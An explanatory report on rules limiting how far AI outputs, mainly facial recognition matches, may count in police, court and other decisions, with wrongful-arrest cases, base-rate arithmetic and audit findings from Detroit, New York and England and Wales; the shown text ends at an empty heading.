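# Rules that limit what an AI output may count as in later decisions

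## What it means to limit the standing of an AI output

Institutions that use artificial intelligence (AI) often decide in advance how much a system's output may count in a person's later decision. Police departments, courts, hospitals, insurers and lenders all have such rules. Facial recognition software, for example, compares a photograph of an unknown person with photographs of known people and returns the faces that most resemble it. Suppose that after a robbery it returns the picture of a man who lives nearby. The same match could have very different consequences for him, depending on how much it counts for. A detective could treat it as a tip and check where he was that day, a judge could treat it as grounds for a warrant to arrest him or search his home, and a jury could treat it as proof that he was the robber.

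American courts are deciding whether a face recognition match can justify an arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who accuses a detective of identifying him as a check fraud suspect from a face match alone. Meredith ruled that constitutional protections forbid arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint cites the police department's own policy, which allowed face matches to be used only as a source of leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

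The policy that Osorio cites is a status rule, meaning a law, policy or label that sets what an AI output may count as in a later decision.

### The main forms of status rule

The usual rule in policing is "lead only", which means that an AI output may direct further inquiry but does not identify a person or justify an arrest. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has a detailed version of this rule. Its *Facial Recognition* (2026) says that a match alone does not give officers a basis for a stop, probable cause for an arrest, or grounds for a search warrant. Probable cause is the level of evidence that US law requires before an arrest or an arrest warrant. A brief street stop requires less evidence, but under the NYPD rule a match alone is not enough for that either. The report that goes into the detective's case file also carries a notice that the match alone is not probable cause.

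Other rules require corroboration, meaning further evidence that supports the conclusion and does not derive from the AI output. The NYPD combines this requirement with its lead-only rule, so investigators must establish probable cause with other corroborating evidence. Indiana requires corroboration earlier. Under a state law that took effect in 2026, police who use facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence against that person, as Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) note in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. In Maryland, Montgomery County Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2022) says that a match does not establish probable cause "without further investigation". This requirement is weaker, because an officer can investigate further without finding any corroborating evidence.

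A sole-basis rule forbids basing a decision on the AI output alone. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Facial Recognition* combines this rule with a lead-only rule. Staff must treat potential matches as leads only, and may not use them as the sole basis for an arrest or an identification. Read strictly, the lead-only rule demands much more, because the remaining evidence has to justify the arrest without the match. Under a sole-basis rule alone, the match still counts towards the arrest, so a little extra evidence may be enough.

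Many outputs outside police investigation are advisory, meaning that a human decision-maker may or must consider them but is free to reject them. For instance, a judge deciding on bail may receive a score that estimates the risk of a missed court date, and may still release a defendant scored as high-risk or detain one scored as low-risk. A decision against the system's recommendation is called an override. Advisory rules require a person to decide but need not require any further evidence, so their effect depends on whether that person is willing to override the system.

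One-way rules let the system settle a case in one direction only. In parts of US mortgage lending, for example, software can approve an application, but a person must review any that it does not approve. This protects applicants from mistaken refusals by the software but does not prevent mistaken approvals.

### Accuracy, confidence and standing

People often confuse accuracy, confidence, and what an institution lets an output count as. Accuracy is how often outputs of a certain kind are right under given conditions. Confidence is a figure that the system attaches to a single output. If the system is well calibrated, the two match, so about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right.

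Many systems produce a score that looks like a measure of confidence but isn't one. A face-matching score measures resemblance, and the wrong person can closely resemble the person being searched for. Argueta and colleagues showed this by searching galleries for people whose own photographs they had excluded, so that the top result was always somebody else. On a scale where identical images score 1, the average similarity between the probe image and the top result rose from 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images to 0.41 in a gallery of about 24,000.

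An output has standing only if an institution gives it standing, however accurate it is. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes an election dispute before Bulgaria's Constitutional Court in which the evidence included metadata from voting machines, such as the time of each vote. The court declined to treat the metadata as directly related to the election results because the country's Election Code does not recognise it as an official way of reporting them, and perfectly accurate times would not have changed that.

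Weak evidence can also have strong standing. If a witness picks a face from a photo lineup, the police may go straight to that person's home. But in a lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants picked the right man only 54.9% of the time when his photograph was included.

### Why an accurate output may still have limited standing

One reason for limiting what a match may count as is the base rate, which is the share of the people searched who are guilty. In an invented example, police search 1,000,000 photographs with software that makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons. The software correctly rules out 99.999% of innocent people but still returns about 10 of them. If it also returns the culprit, the police have about 11 matches, and a person picked at random from them has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being the culprit. If the culprit's photograph is not among those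 searched, the chance is zero.

Further evidence raises the 9% by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the person is guilty than if the person is innocent. Multiplying the odds of guilt, here 1 to 10, by that ratio gives the new odds. Independent evidence with a ratio of 100 brings the odds to 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%. A witness choosing among lookalikes might supply a ratio of 1.5, which brings the odds to 1.5 to 10 and raises the probability only to about 13%.

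The ratio of 1.5 is also invented, but the lineup experiment suggests what is realistic. Argueta and colleagues had 104 participants learn a man's face by sorting photographs, then look at six pictures one at a time. Participants picked the right man 54.9% of the time when he was there. When the researchers replaced him with his closest lookalike from the 24,000-image gallery, participants picked the lookalike 20.2% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is about 2.7, which would raise the 9% in the example to about 21%. With lookalikes from the 500-image gallery, the ratio was about 6.7, so the witness's choice was weaker evidence when the gallery was larger. Police galleries can be far larger than either, and one wrongful arrest in Michigan followed a search of some 49 million photographs. However, the exact ratios may not apply to real witnesses, because participants took the test minutes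 after studying the faces and all the photographs were of Black men.

A lineup that includes a suspect found by face search software is weak evidence because it is not independent of the search. The software picks out people who look like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit will see the likeness whether or not the suspect is guilty. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) made a similar argument in a court brief, calling a witness identification based solely on a face search "inherently suggestive". A phone record or a recovered stolen card does not depend on whether the suspect looks like the culprit.

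Real systems usually rank their results, so the top candidate's starting probability may well be above 9%. If it is 40%, again an invented figure, the weak witness raises it to 50%, and the strong independent evidence raises it to more than 98%. Even with the higher starting probability, an arrest still needs good evidence from outside the search.

The strength of a match as evidence depends heavily on how many innocent people the search can be expected to return, which is the size of the gallery multiplied by the false-match rate. In the example it is 10. If detectives had instead begun with ten suspects, one of them guilty, and compared only those ten photographs, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.0001, and a match by the same software would be close to conclusive. Status rules tend not to draw such fine distinctions. Argueta and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that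 adjusts how it conducts or interprets a lineup according to the size of the gallery searched.

Forensic statisticians have argued for more than two decades over the same problem in DNA databases. *Forensic identification* (2012) finds that enlarging a database always makes it more likely to contain the culprit, but in many cases makes it less likely that a single match is the culprit. Under the Bayesian formula discussed in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021), however, a match becomes stronger evidence as the database grows, because fewer possible culprits remain outside it. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, traces the disagreement to different conditions. False DNA matches are so rare that a bigger database barely weakens a match as evidence, while systems that watch for many kinds of coincidence produce many false alerts.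 In Pollanen's example, a system monitors 1,000 attributes, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. In a city of one million innocent people, it flags about 226.

Better software would weaken the statistical argument, but it would not settle who answers for a mistake. An officer who applies for a warrant can face questions from a judge and, later, a lawsuit. In Osorio's case, Meredith held that the detective could not, at this stage, claim qualified immunity, the doctrine that shields US officials from many such suits. For this reason, some institutions require approval from named people. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) requires written approval from two commanding officers before an arrest or warrant request that follows a match. Their approval records who relied on the match, though it does not make the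 match stronger evidence.

Limited standing also protects the right to contest a decision. A defendant's lawyer can ask a witness how far away she stood and how good the light was, but can't question a similarity score that way. A rule that requires other evidence gives the defence something it can examine. This doesn't help if the police conceal their use of the AI system. The ACLU of Ohio reports that in a murder case, Cleveland police obtained a warrant to search a man's home without telling the judge that they were relying on face recognition. The trial judge suppressed the evidence they found, and prosecutors appealed.

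Despite these reasons for limiting an output's standing, letting people set it aside will make some decisions worse when the system outperforms the human judgment it would replace. The lineup figures show how unreliable some long-accepted evidence is.

### How status rules fail

Rules that limit what an AI output may count as work only if people follow them, and automation bias makes that harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a detective told to verify a software match may compare the two photographs, see that they look alike, and consider the match verified. But the software chose the photograph because it looked similar, so the comparison adds almost no new evidence that the match is correct.

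A status rule can fail because people treat the output as settled. The ACLU of Maryland (2026) describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident who had never been to Maryland but spent months in jail there after a false facial recognition match. It says police followed up the match with only a visual comparison. A Washington Post investigation found that US police regularly arrest people based on facial recognition alone, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. Such arrests also happen in departments with rules. In a separate letter on police policy, the ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning against relying only on the match.

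The opposite failure is to ignore an output that should have been used. A detective may leave a correct lead unexplored because the policy describes matches as weak, or a doctor may dismiss an accurate alert after too many false ones. This failure is harder to see because nobody sues over an unexplored lead, and it can be hard to establish even in a public case. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who released a drunk-driving suspect in November 2026. The judge found no probable cause after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report. If the officer's observations were sound and the report recorded them faithfully, the judge rejected good evidence because of the tool used to write it up, but if the tool had changed the account, the judge was right not to rely on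 it.

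## Facial recognition in US policing: an investigative lead only

American police departments have told their officers for years that a face match is a lead and not an identification. Under Detroit's 2019 policy, which the ACLU of Maryland quotes in a letter to the state's police, a match "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT" (capitals in the original). The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department and the NYPD have lead-only rules with similar wording. Because the wording varies so little, a suspect's treatment depends mostly on what detectives accept as further evidence and whether anyone who handles the case after them learns that software supplied the name.

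### Policies and statutes

A departmental policy is an instruction to staff, who can be disciplined for breaking it. The NYPD warns of administrative and criminal penalties for misusing facial recognition. But a breach of policy does not by itself make an arrest unconstitutional, and a department can change its policy at any time.

Under a 2024 Maryland law, a facial recognition match may not be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Police may use a match to establish either one only if they also have "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Read literally, this requires additional evidence strong enough to justify the arrest without the match, so the match can serve only as a lead. A prosecutor could argue that the law requires only some independent support, because under the literal reading the legislature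 would have had no reason to mention using a match to establish probable cause.

The meaning of "independently obtained" is also unclear. A photo lineup is a separate step from the search, but the search determines whose photograph goes into it. The ACLU of Maryland asked the Maryland State Police to rule out lineups as independent evidence in the model policy that the law requires them to write. Any agency in the state that uses the technology must follow that policy.

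Indiana also uses a statute to require other evidence before a lineup. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

### From the camera to the judge

Under the NYPD's policy, a detective who has a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, sends it with a case number to the department's facial recognition investigators. An investigator checks that the request has a permitted purpose and chooses the probe image, which the investigator may crop, rotate or brighten. The software compares the image with the department's arrest and parole photographs and returns a pool of candidates. Searching any other collection requires approval from three senior officials.

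Other police forces search much larger collections. Some use Clearview AI, a company that has gathered more than 50 billion photographs from the internet, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

At most one candidate can be the person in the probe image, so nearly all of them are false matches. The investigator compares each face with the probe image by eye, looking at features such as the ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. Other investigators review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. These reviews can rule out candidates who only broadly resemble the suspect, but they protect a close lookalike less. The detective also runs a background check, which could better protect a lookalike, for instance by showing that the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime.

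If the supervisor approves a candidate, the detective receives a report with a notice that the match is not probable cause. The NYPD applies its lead-only rule to this reviewed result as well as to the software's raw output, so a candidate is still only a lead after several trained people have approved it.

The notice goes into the detective's case file and might not go any further. If the next step is a photo lineup, the witness sees the candidate's picture among several others and does not learn why it was included. This is sensible, because a witness who knew that software had picked one of the faces might try to guess which. But if the witness picks the candidate, the file then contains an eyewitness identification, which is much more persuasive than the software match.

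The detective then applies for a warrant by giving a judge a sworn statement of the evidence. The judge relies on what the detective includes, so if the statement mentions the witness's choice but not the software, the judge cannot know that the case began with a search for similar faces. Leaving out the warning does the most damage at this step, because the judge is the one person in the process whose job is to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

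Police in Cleveland left the match out of a warrant application in the murder case mentioned earlier, according to the ACLU of Ohio. After a killing in February 2024, they took footage from a nearby convenience store of someone who fitted the suspect's description. A state intelligence group ran the image through Clearview AI, which states that its results are inadmissible in court. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that Judge Richard McMonagle compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause alone. If anything, the comparison overstates the match's value, because an anonymous caller may give details that police can check, such as where a gun is hidden, while a face match gives them only a name and a likeness.

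Officers far away may act on a warrant once a judge has signed it, and they normally rely on the judge's approval rather than weigh the evidence again. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained, so a warning in a Fargo case file could hardly have helped her. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists her case among known wrongful arrests. Fargo now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match.

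The defence may not hear about the match either. In Maryland, prosecutors disclosed a face search to a defendant named Johnson so late that the state's Appellate Court reversed his conviction, according to the Public Justice Center, a legal advocacy organisation that filed a brief in the case. The state could not name the program that produced the match, so the court concluded that postponing the trial would not have made it fair, because Johnson's lawyers would have had nothing more to examine.

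### Robert Williams and other arrests that followed a warning

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 became the best-known example of a false face match. Facial recognition software had wrongly identified him as the man in a boutique's surveillance footage. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that police took him from his home in front of his family and held him overnight, and that he told them "No, this is not me" when they then showed him two images from the footage.

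The officer responsible for the arrest had received a warning that a match was only an investigative lead and that further investigation had to establish any connection to the crime. The police also had a person's identification of Williams, but it was wrong too. The ACLU of Maryland says the warrant rested on nothing else. The police apparently did not show Williams the images until he had spent a night in custody.

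The same officer was responsible for the wrongful arrest of Michael Oliver, which also followed a false match and a mistaken identification. Williams sued Detroit in 2021, and a 2024 settlement changed the city's rules.

While the 2019 policy was in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and armed robbery. The only step the police took after the facial recognition match was a photo lineup, which appeared to confirm it. The ACLU of Maryland argues that surveillance footage and witness interviews would easily have established that the robber was not visibly pregnant. In New Jersey, the officer who arrested Nijeer Parks had a report that read "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST".

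The ACLU of Maryland knew of at least seven wrongful arrests after false matches when it wrote its letter in 2024. In most of them, police had received a warning about the limits of a match, and the letter quotes the warning or policy that applied to Williams, Oliver, Parks and Woodruff. In six cases, police had also obtained an identification from a person before they applied for a warrant. Officers in most of these cases could therefore say that they had not relied on the match alone, although the evidence they added was poor.

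Similar arrests have continued. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the case of Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old man from Fort Myers, Florida. Software identified him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. His lawyers say that he had never been there and that police let the software "stand in for an investigation". In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) investigated a wrongful arrest in the Jacksonville area and found failures at nearly every step of the justice process. The man was never convicted, but clearing up the mistake cost him $45,000.

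### Why a photo lineup is weak corroboration

A lineup is meant to test the witness as well as the suspect. Police place the suspect's photograph among those of fillers, people they know to be innocent who fit the witness's description. If the suspect is innocent too, he should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler, and the police will learn not to rely on that witness.

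A face search undermines a lineup because it picks a suspect who looks like the culprit, while the fillers may only share his age, build and hair colour. The witness is likely to choose the suspect even if he is innocent. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, made this point to the Washington Post, according to Biometric Update. Henry Perritt, a legal scholar who defends the technology, has also written that the witness's choice may be so closely tied to the match that it "lacks independence".

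The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues showed that a larger gallery makes the problem worse. Better software may not help, because if the culprit's photograph is missing from the gallery, a search that is better at finding similar faces will return a wrong match that looks more like the culprit.

Police could choose fillers who resemble the probe image as closely as the suspect does, perhaps from the same list of candidates. In a lineup of six, a witness who guessed would then pick an innocent suspect only about one time in six. However, even a witness who remembers the culprit well would find it hard to choose among six people who look so alike, so police would lose some correct identifications.

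The ACLU of Maryland recommends a different remedy, based on Detroit's rules after the Williams settlement. Before a lineup, a supervisor would have to confirm that police had reliable evidence against the suspect from outside the face search. Even if the witness then picked the suspect, the match and the lineup together would not be enough for an arrest warrant. Police would also need evidence that could have contradicted the match, such as records of where the suspect was or a description the witness gave before the search. In Woodruff's case, a detective could have obtained such evidence within minutes by asking whether the robber was pregnant.

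### What the Washington Post found

The cases above came to light one at a time, so they cannot show how often police skip corroboration. For an investigation published in January 2025, the Washington Post requested records from police departments across the country. It identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 of those 40 departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Among the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Those 15 were in 12 states.

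Most of these arrests violated the department's own policy, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, a summary of the prize-winning project. Officers often "confirmed" a match by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a witness a photo lineup. The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time. In one, St. Louis police arrested Chris Gatlin, who spent 16 months in detention. Police failures in the eight cases included not checking alibis and disregarding obvious physical differences. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) adds that police ignored other contradictory evidence, even DNA.

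Of the 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to judge, 15 (65%) had made at least one unsupported arrest. The other 52 departments shared either no arrest records or records too thin to judge, so the true share among all 75 could be anywhere from 20% to 89%. The figures also count departments, not arrests, so a department that made one unsupported arrest in several years counts the same as one that made one every week. Police can break the rule and still catch the right person, so some of the people arrested were presumably guilty.

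Outright bans did not always stop police from using facial recognition either. Police in Austin and San Francisco, where local law bans the technology, repeatedly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his arrest for check fraud may show what courts will do when a department's policy fails to stop an arrest. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer "failed to completely and adequately investigate or verify" who the suspect was. On November 6, 2026, Judge Meredith of the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky allowed the case to continue.

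The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures and requires probable cause for a warrant. An officer who obtains a warrant is usually protected against legal challenges, because a judge has found the evidence sufficient. That protection weakens if the officer left important facts out of the warrant application. Courts then commonly ask whether a complete application would still have shown probable cause.

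Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he concluded that Osorio was the man at the bank. According to Osorio, software had suggested his name and nothing else supported the identification. The omission therefore matters as much as the weakness of the match, because a judge who had read about the match could have refused the warrant, and Osorio would not have gone to jail.

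Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Qualified immunity generally protects officials unless existing law already made clear that their conduct was unlawful. This can favour officers who use a new technology, since there may be no earlier case about it. Meredith still denied immunity at this stage. His ruling suggests that the long-standing requirement of probable cause was clear enough, even if the source of the suspicion was new.

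The ruling is early and does not bind other courts. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith was also considering a match without corroboration, so his ruling leaves open whether a witness's choice from a photo lineup would have been enough to support the warrant. Police had such a witness identification in many of the earlier wrongful arrests.

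### Few known errors, and an unknown number of arrests

One defence of current practice is that the rule is sound but some officers break it. Biometric Update's account of the Post's findings blames the police, not the software. An arrest in Reno, Nevada, fits this view. According to the complaint described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer, Jager, later testified that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there had been none. Jager took full responsibility for the wrongful arrest of a man named Killinger.

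Woodruff's arrest is harder to explain in this way. Detroit's policy called for further investigation, which the detectives did by holding a lineup. The passage that the ACLU of Maryland quotes from the policy did not rule out lineups as too closely tied to the match. If a rule requires more evidence without specifying what kind, an officer can follow it and still arrest a lookalike. Better discipline might have prevented the arrest in Reno, but Detroit also needed a rule that specified which evidence counted.

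Supporters of the technology also argue that mistakes are rare. When Williams sued Detroit, they called his arrest an unfortunate but isolated mistake, the ACLU of Georgia recalls. By June 2026 there were more than a dozen known cases, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). That is a small number for a whole country, and it has to be weighed against the crimes that police solved with the help of a match. The NYPD has used facial recognition since 2011 and says it has never arrested anyone solely on the results. This could be true even if some of its arrests had no independent support, because an arrest that follows both a match and a lineup does not rest solely on facial recognition.

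Nobody knows how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest in the US, because nobody has national counts of the arrests that followed a match or of how many of those were of the wrong person. The number of searches would be a poor substitute, because many searches produce no usable candidate and so cannot lead to an arrest.

Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that the software performs almost perfectly on clear photographs, but that no independent test has measured its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

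Many wrongful arrests that began with a face search may never be linked to it. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that The Washington Post obtained records of facial recognition in more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years, from departments in 15 states, and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. If a defendant never learns about the search, a false match that led to a mistaken identification will look like an ordinary error by a witness. Dividing the dozen or so known cases by these 1,000 investigations would not give a valid rate of wrongful arrests, because the cases come from the whole country and the records come only from departments that agreed to share them.

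The publicly known cases could greatly understate how often face matches lead to wrongful arrests. Suppose that police make 2,000 arrests after face matches and that 100 are of the wrong person, an error rate of 5%. If only one in ten of the people wrongly arrested finds out about the search and makes the case public, there will be 10 known errors, and the rate will appear to be 0.5%. There would also be 10 known errors if only 10 had occurred and all had become public. Distinguishing between these situations would require records that connect each search to any arrest that followed, the other evidence for that arrest and the outcome of the case.

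## What audits of police facial recognition found in Detroit, New York, and England and Wales

Outside bodies have examined police use of facial recognition in three places, providing some of the missing information. In Detroit, a court settlement required stricter rules and a review of old cases. New York City's Department of Investigation and the police inspectorate for England and Wales published findings in November 2026.

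### Detroit after the Williams settlement

The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit changed the rule that had let Detroit detectives rely on a photo lineup in Porcha Woodruff's case. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match and the resulting lineup. They also need independent, reliable evidence against a person before showing a witness that person's photograph. The order matters because detectives may find it hard to treat the remaining evidence as weak once a witness has confidently picked a face.

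The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU, which represented Williams. Warrants are a good place to start such an audit because the application records what police told the judge, so an auditor can set aside the match and the lineup and see what other evidence remains.

According to Detroit's figures, police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, one of which produced a lead. The city has roughly 640,000 residents, and at New York's rate of searches per resident it would have run about 2,000. The rule governs what detectives do after a lead, so one lead is not enough to show whether they follow it.

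The low number could instead mean that the settlement deterred detectives from searching. They now need outside evidence before they can hold a lineup, so a match saves them less work than it used to. Fewer searches would protect innocent people who resemble a suspect, but detectives would also lose some correct leads. The search figures cannot show how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

Detectives may also have turned to other methods. They could ask another agency to run a search, as police in Austin and San Francisco did, and Detroit's count might not include it. They could also look for suspects with licence plate readers or phone location records, which have their own errors and may be subject to weaker rules. An auditor could test for this by sampling arrests and checking how detectives first got each suspect's name.

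### New York: missing reviews and an arrest eight inches out

Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, was 36 when New York police arrested him in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan, after an investigation that used facial recognition. Williams is 6 feet 2, and he told CBS New York that the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. Police held him for two days and prosecutors charged him with indecent exposure, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

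Checking a match against a description of the suspect takes almost no effort and would reveal an eight-inch difference in height. Trained reviewers would miss that difference if they compared only the two faces, however many of them looked.

Williams's lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was later dismissed. The NYPD's rule that a match is only a lead instructs police, but by this stage prosecutors were deciding whether to continue. The defence had to produce evidence of Williams's whereabouts that police could have looked for before arresting him.

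Legal Aid counts his arrest among seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition that it has seen in five years. The true number in the city may well be higher, because Legal Aid knows mainly about its own clients. In August 2025 its digital forensics unit asked the city's inspector general for the NYPD to investigate, in a letter headed *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025).

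The inspector general's office, part of the Department of Investigation, included the letter in a report released on November 17, 2026. The office found that the NYPD largely complies with the city law that requires the department to publish policies on its surveillance technologies, but it also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. Both findings can be true because the law is mainly about disclosure, and a department can publish a good policy and then fail to follow it. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

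The clearest breach was skipping the supervisor's review that should take place before a candidate reaches a detective. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without this review. The division's total number of searches is uncertain, because the article attributes some 26,000 searches in 2025 to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, while CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence Division. An estimate of about 8,700 unreviewed searches follows only from the second account.

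A missing review does not show that a wrongful arrest followed. Many of these searches may have produced no usable candidate, and a detective who received an unreviewed match could still have investigated it properly. The finding still matters because reviews leave a signature, which makes them easy for the department to check. If supervisors often missed them, the department has little reason to assume that detectives always carried out the later inquiries, which are harder to monitor.

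CaraComp reports that investigators also broke department policy by using public photographs of high-profile people in place of probe images. If the security footage is too poor to search, for example, an investigator might submit a picture of a celebrity who resembles the suspect. The software would look for people who resemble the celebrity. Even a perfect match to the substitute photograph would be weak evidence of who committed the crime, and a detective who saw only the resulting name could not tell how weak.

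The NYPD also made nearly 100 approved requests for searches of photographs held through US Customs and Border Protection, according to CaraComp. Searching beyond the department's own photographs can find a culprit the police have never arrested, but each match from a larger gallery needs stronger supporting evidence.

The Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations. The NYPD had already revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026, after an amendment to the disclosure law. The city counted searches from the year before, so its count cannot show whether the revision changed anything.

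### England and Wales: intelligence, not evidence

Police in England and Wales treat a match from a retrospective facial recognition search as intelligence that can direct an investigation, not as evidence that can support a case in court. A retrospective search uses an image that police already have, such as a still from a security camera, while live facial recognition compares people passing a camera with a list of wanted people.

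POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the usual steps of a retrospective search. Police compare the suspect's image with reference images in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies any match before passing it to investigators. A search of 16.5 million records would return about 165 false matches at the invented error rate used earlier, one per 100,000 comparisons.

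The officers then have to decide what other evidence they need. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) says that the investigating officer will consider all the evidence and follow up "all reasonable enquiries", as in any normal investigation. This resembles the weaker American rules, which call for further investigation without specifying what it must find. Police in England and Wales usually make arrests without a warrant, for which they need reasonable grounds to suspect the person. No judge weighs the match before such an arrest, so much depends on the officer's judgment and on inspections afterwards.

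The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to inspect, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, because tests had found bias in a search algorithm made by the company Cognitec. It did so even though police were confident that their training, processes and working practices protected the public from the bias, according to the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. The case for continuing to use the algorithm therefore depended on people catching its mistakes.

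HMICFRS found that this protection was unreliable. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that in some cases officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These people are therefore at greater risk when officers fail to check a match.

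A rule that gives every match the same standing does not account for differences in error rates between demographic groups. According to CaraComp, which cites the Federation of American Scientists, even the best-performing system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That figure compares two extreme groups and does not describe the algorithm that British police use. But if error rates differ even by a factor of ten, corroboration adequate for one suspect may be far too weak for another.

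UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure includes searches that returned only innocent people, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If Detroit counts only candidates that a person has reviewed and accepted, the 74% also can't be compared with Detroit's one lead from nine searches.

The inspectors' phrase "some cases" does not show how widespread the problem is. If, hypothetically, officers relied too heavily on the results of only one in 100 searches with a possible match, that would be more than 2,000 searches in a year.

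Police did not always record their use of the technology, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Forces also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so a person could come up in a search and become a suspect only because their photograph was still on file.

In 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to check images against police databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Police had run more than 250,000 searches in 2024. There is good reason to encourage searching, since a South Wales Police study cited by the Home Office found that identifications typically took minutes with the technology and around 14 days without it. But when police are about to close an investigation, they often have no good suspect and little other evidence.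 A search at that point may solve the crime, but it may also produce a name that detectives have few ways to check.

### What the data protection regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, has separately audited police use of facial recognition, starting with South Wales Police and Gwent Police, both early adopters. It published a summary of that first audit in August 2025. The ICO (2025) said the series would check whether forces governed their deployments properly and used personal information lawfully.

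The ICO later audited Leicestershire Police's retrospective facial recognition searches. It also audited Essex Police, which had already paused its live deployments, without a regulator's order, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports good practice and areas for improvement at the two forces.

By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and found inconsistent compliance. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This is possibly because passers-by can see the cameras and officers in a live deployment, while a retrospective search happens at a desk and may go unnoticed unless it goes wrong.

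An auditor checking compliance with data protection law can establish that a police force had a lawful reason to hold a photograph, kept it securely and deleted it on time, but those findings don't show that an officer had enough evidence to arrest the person in it.

### The UK government's planned law

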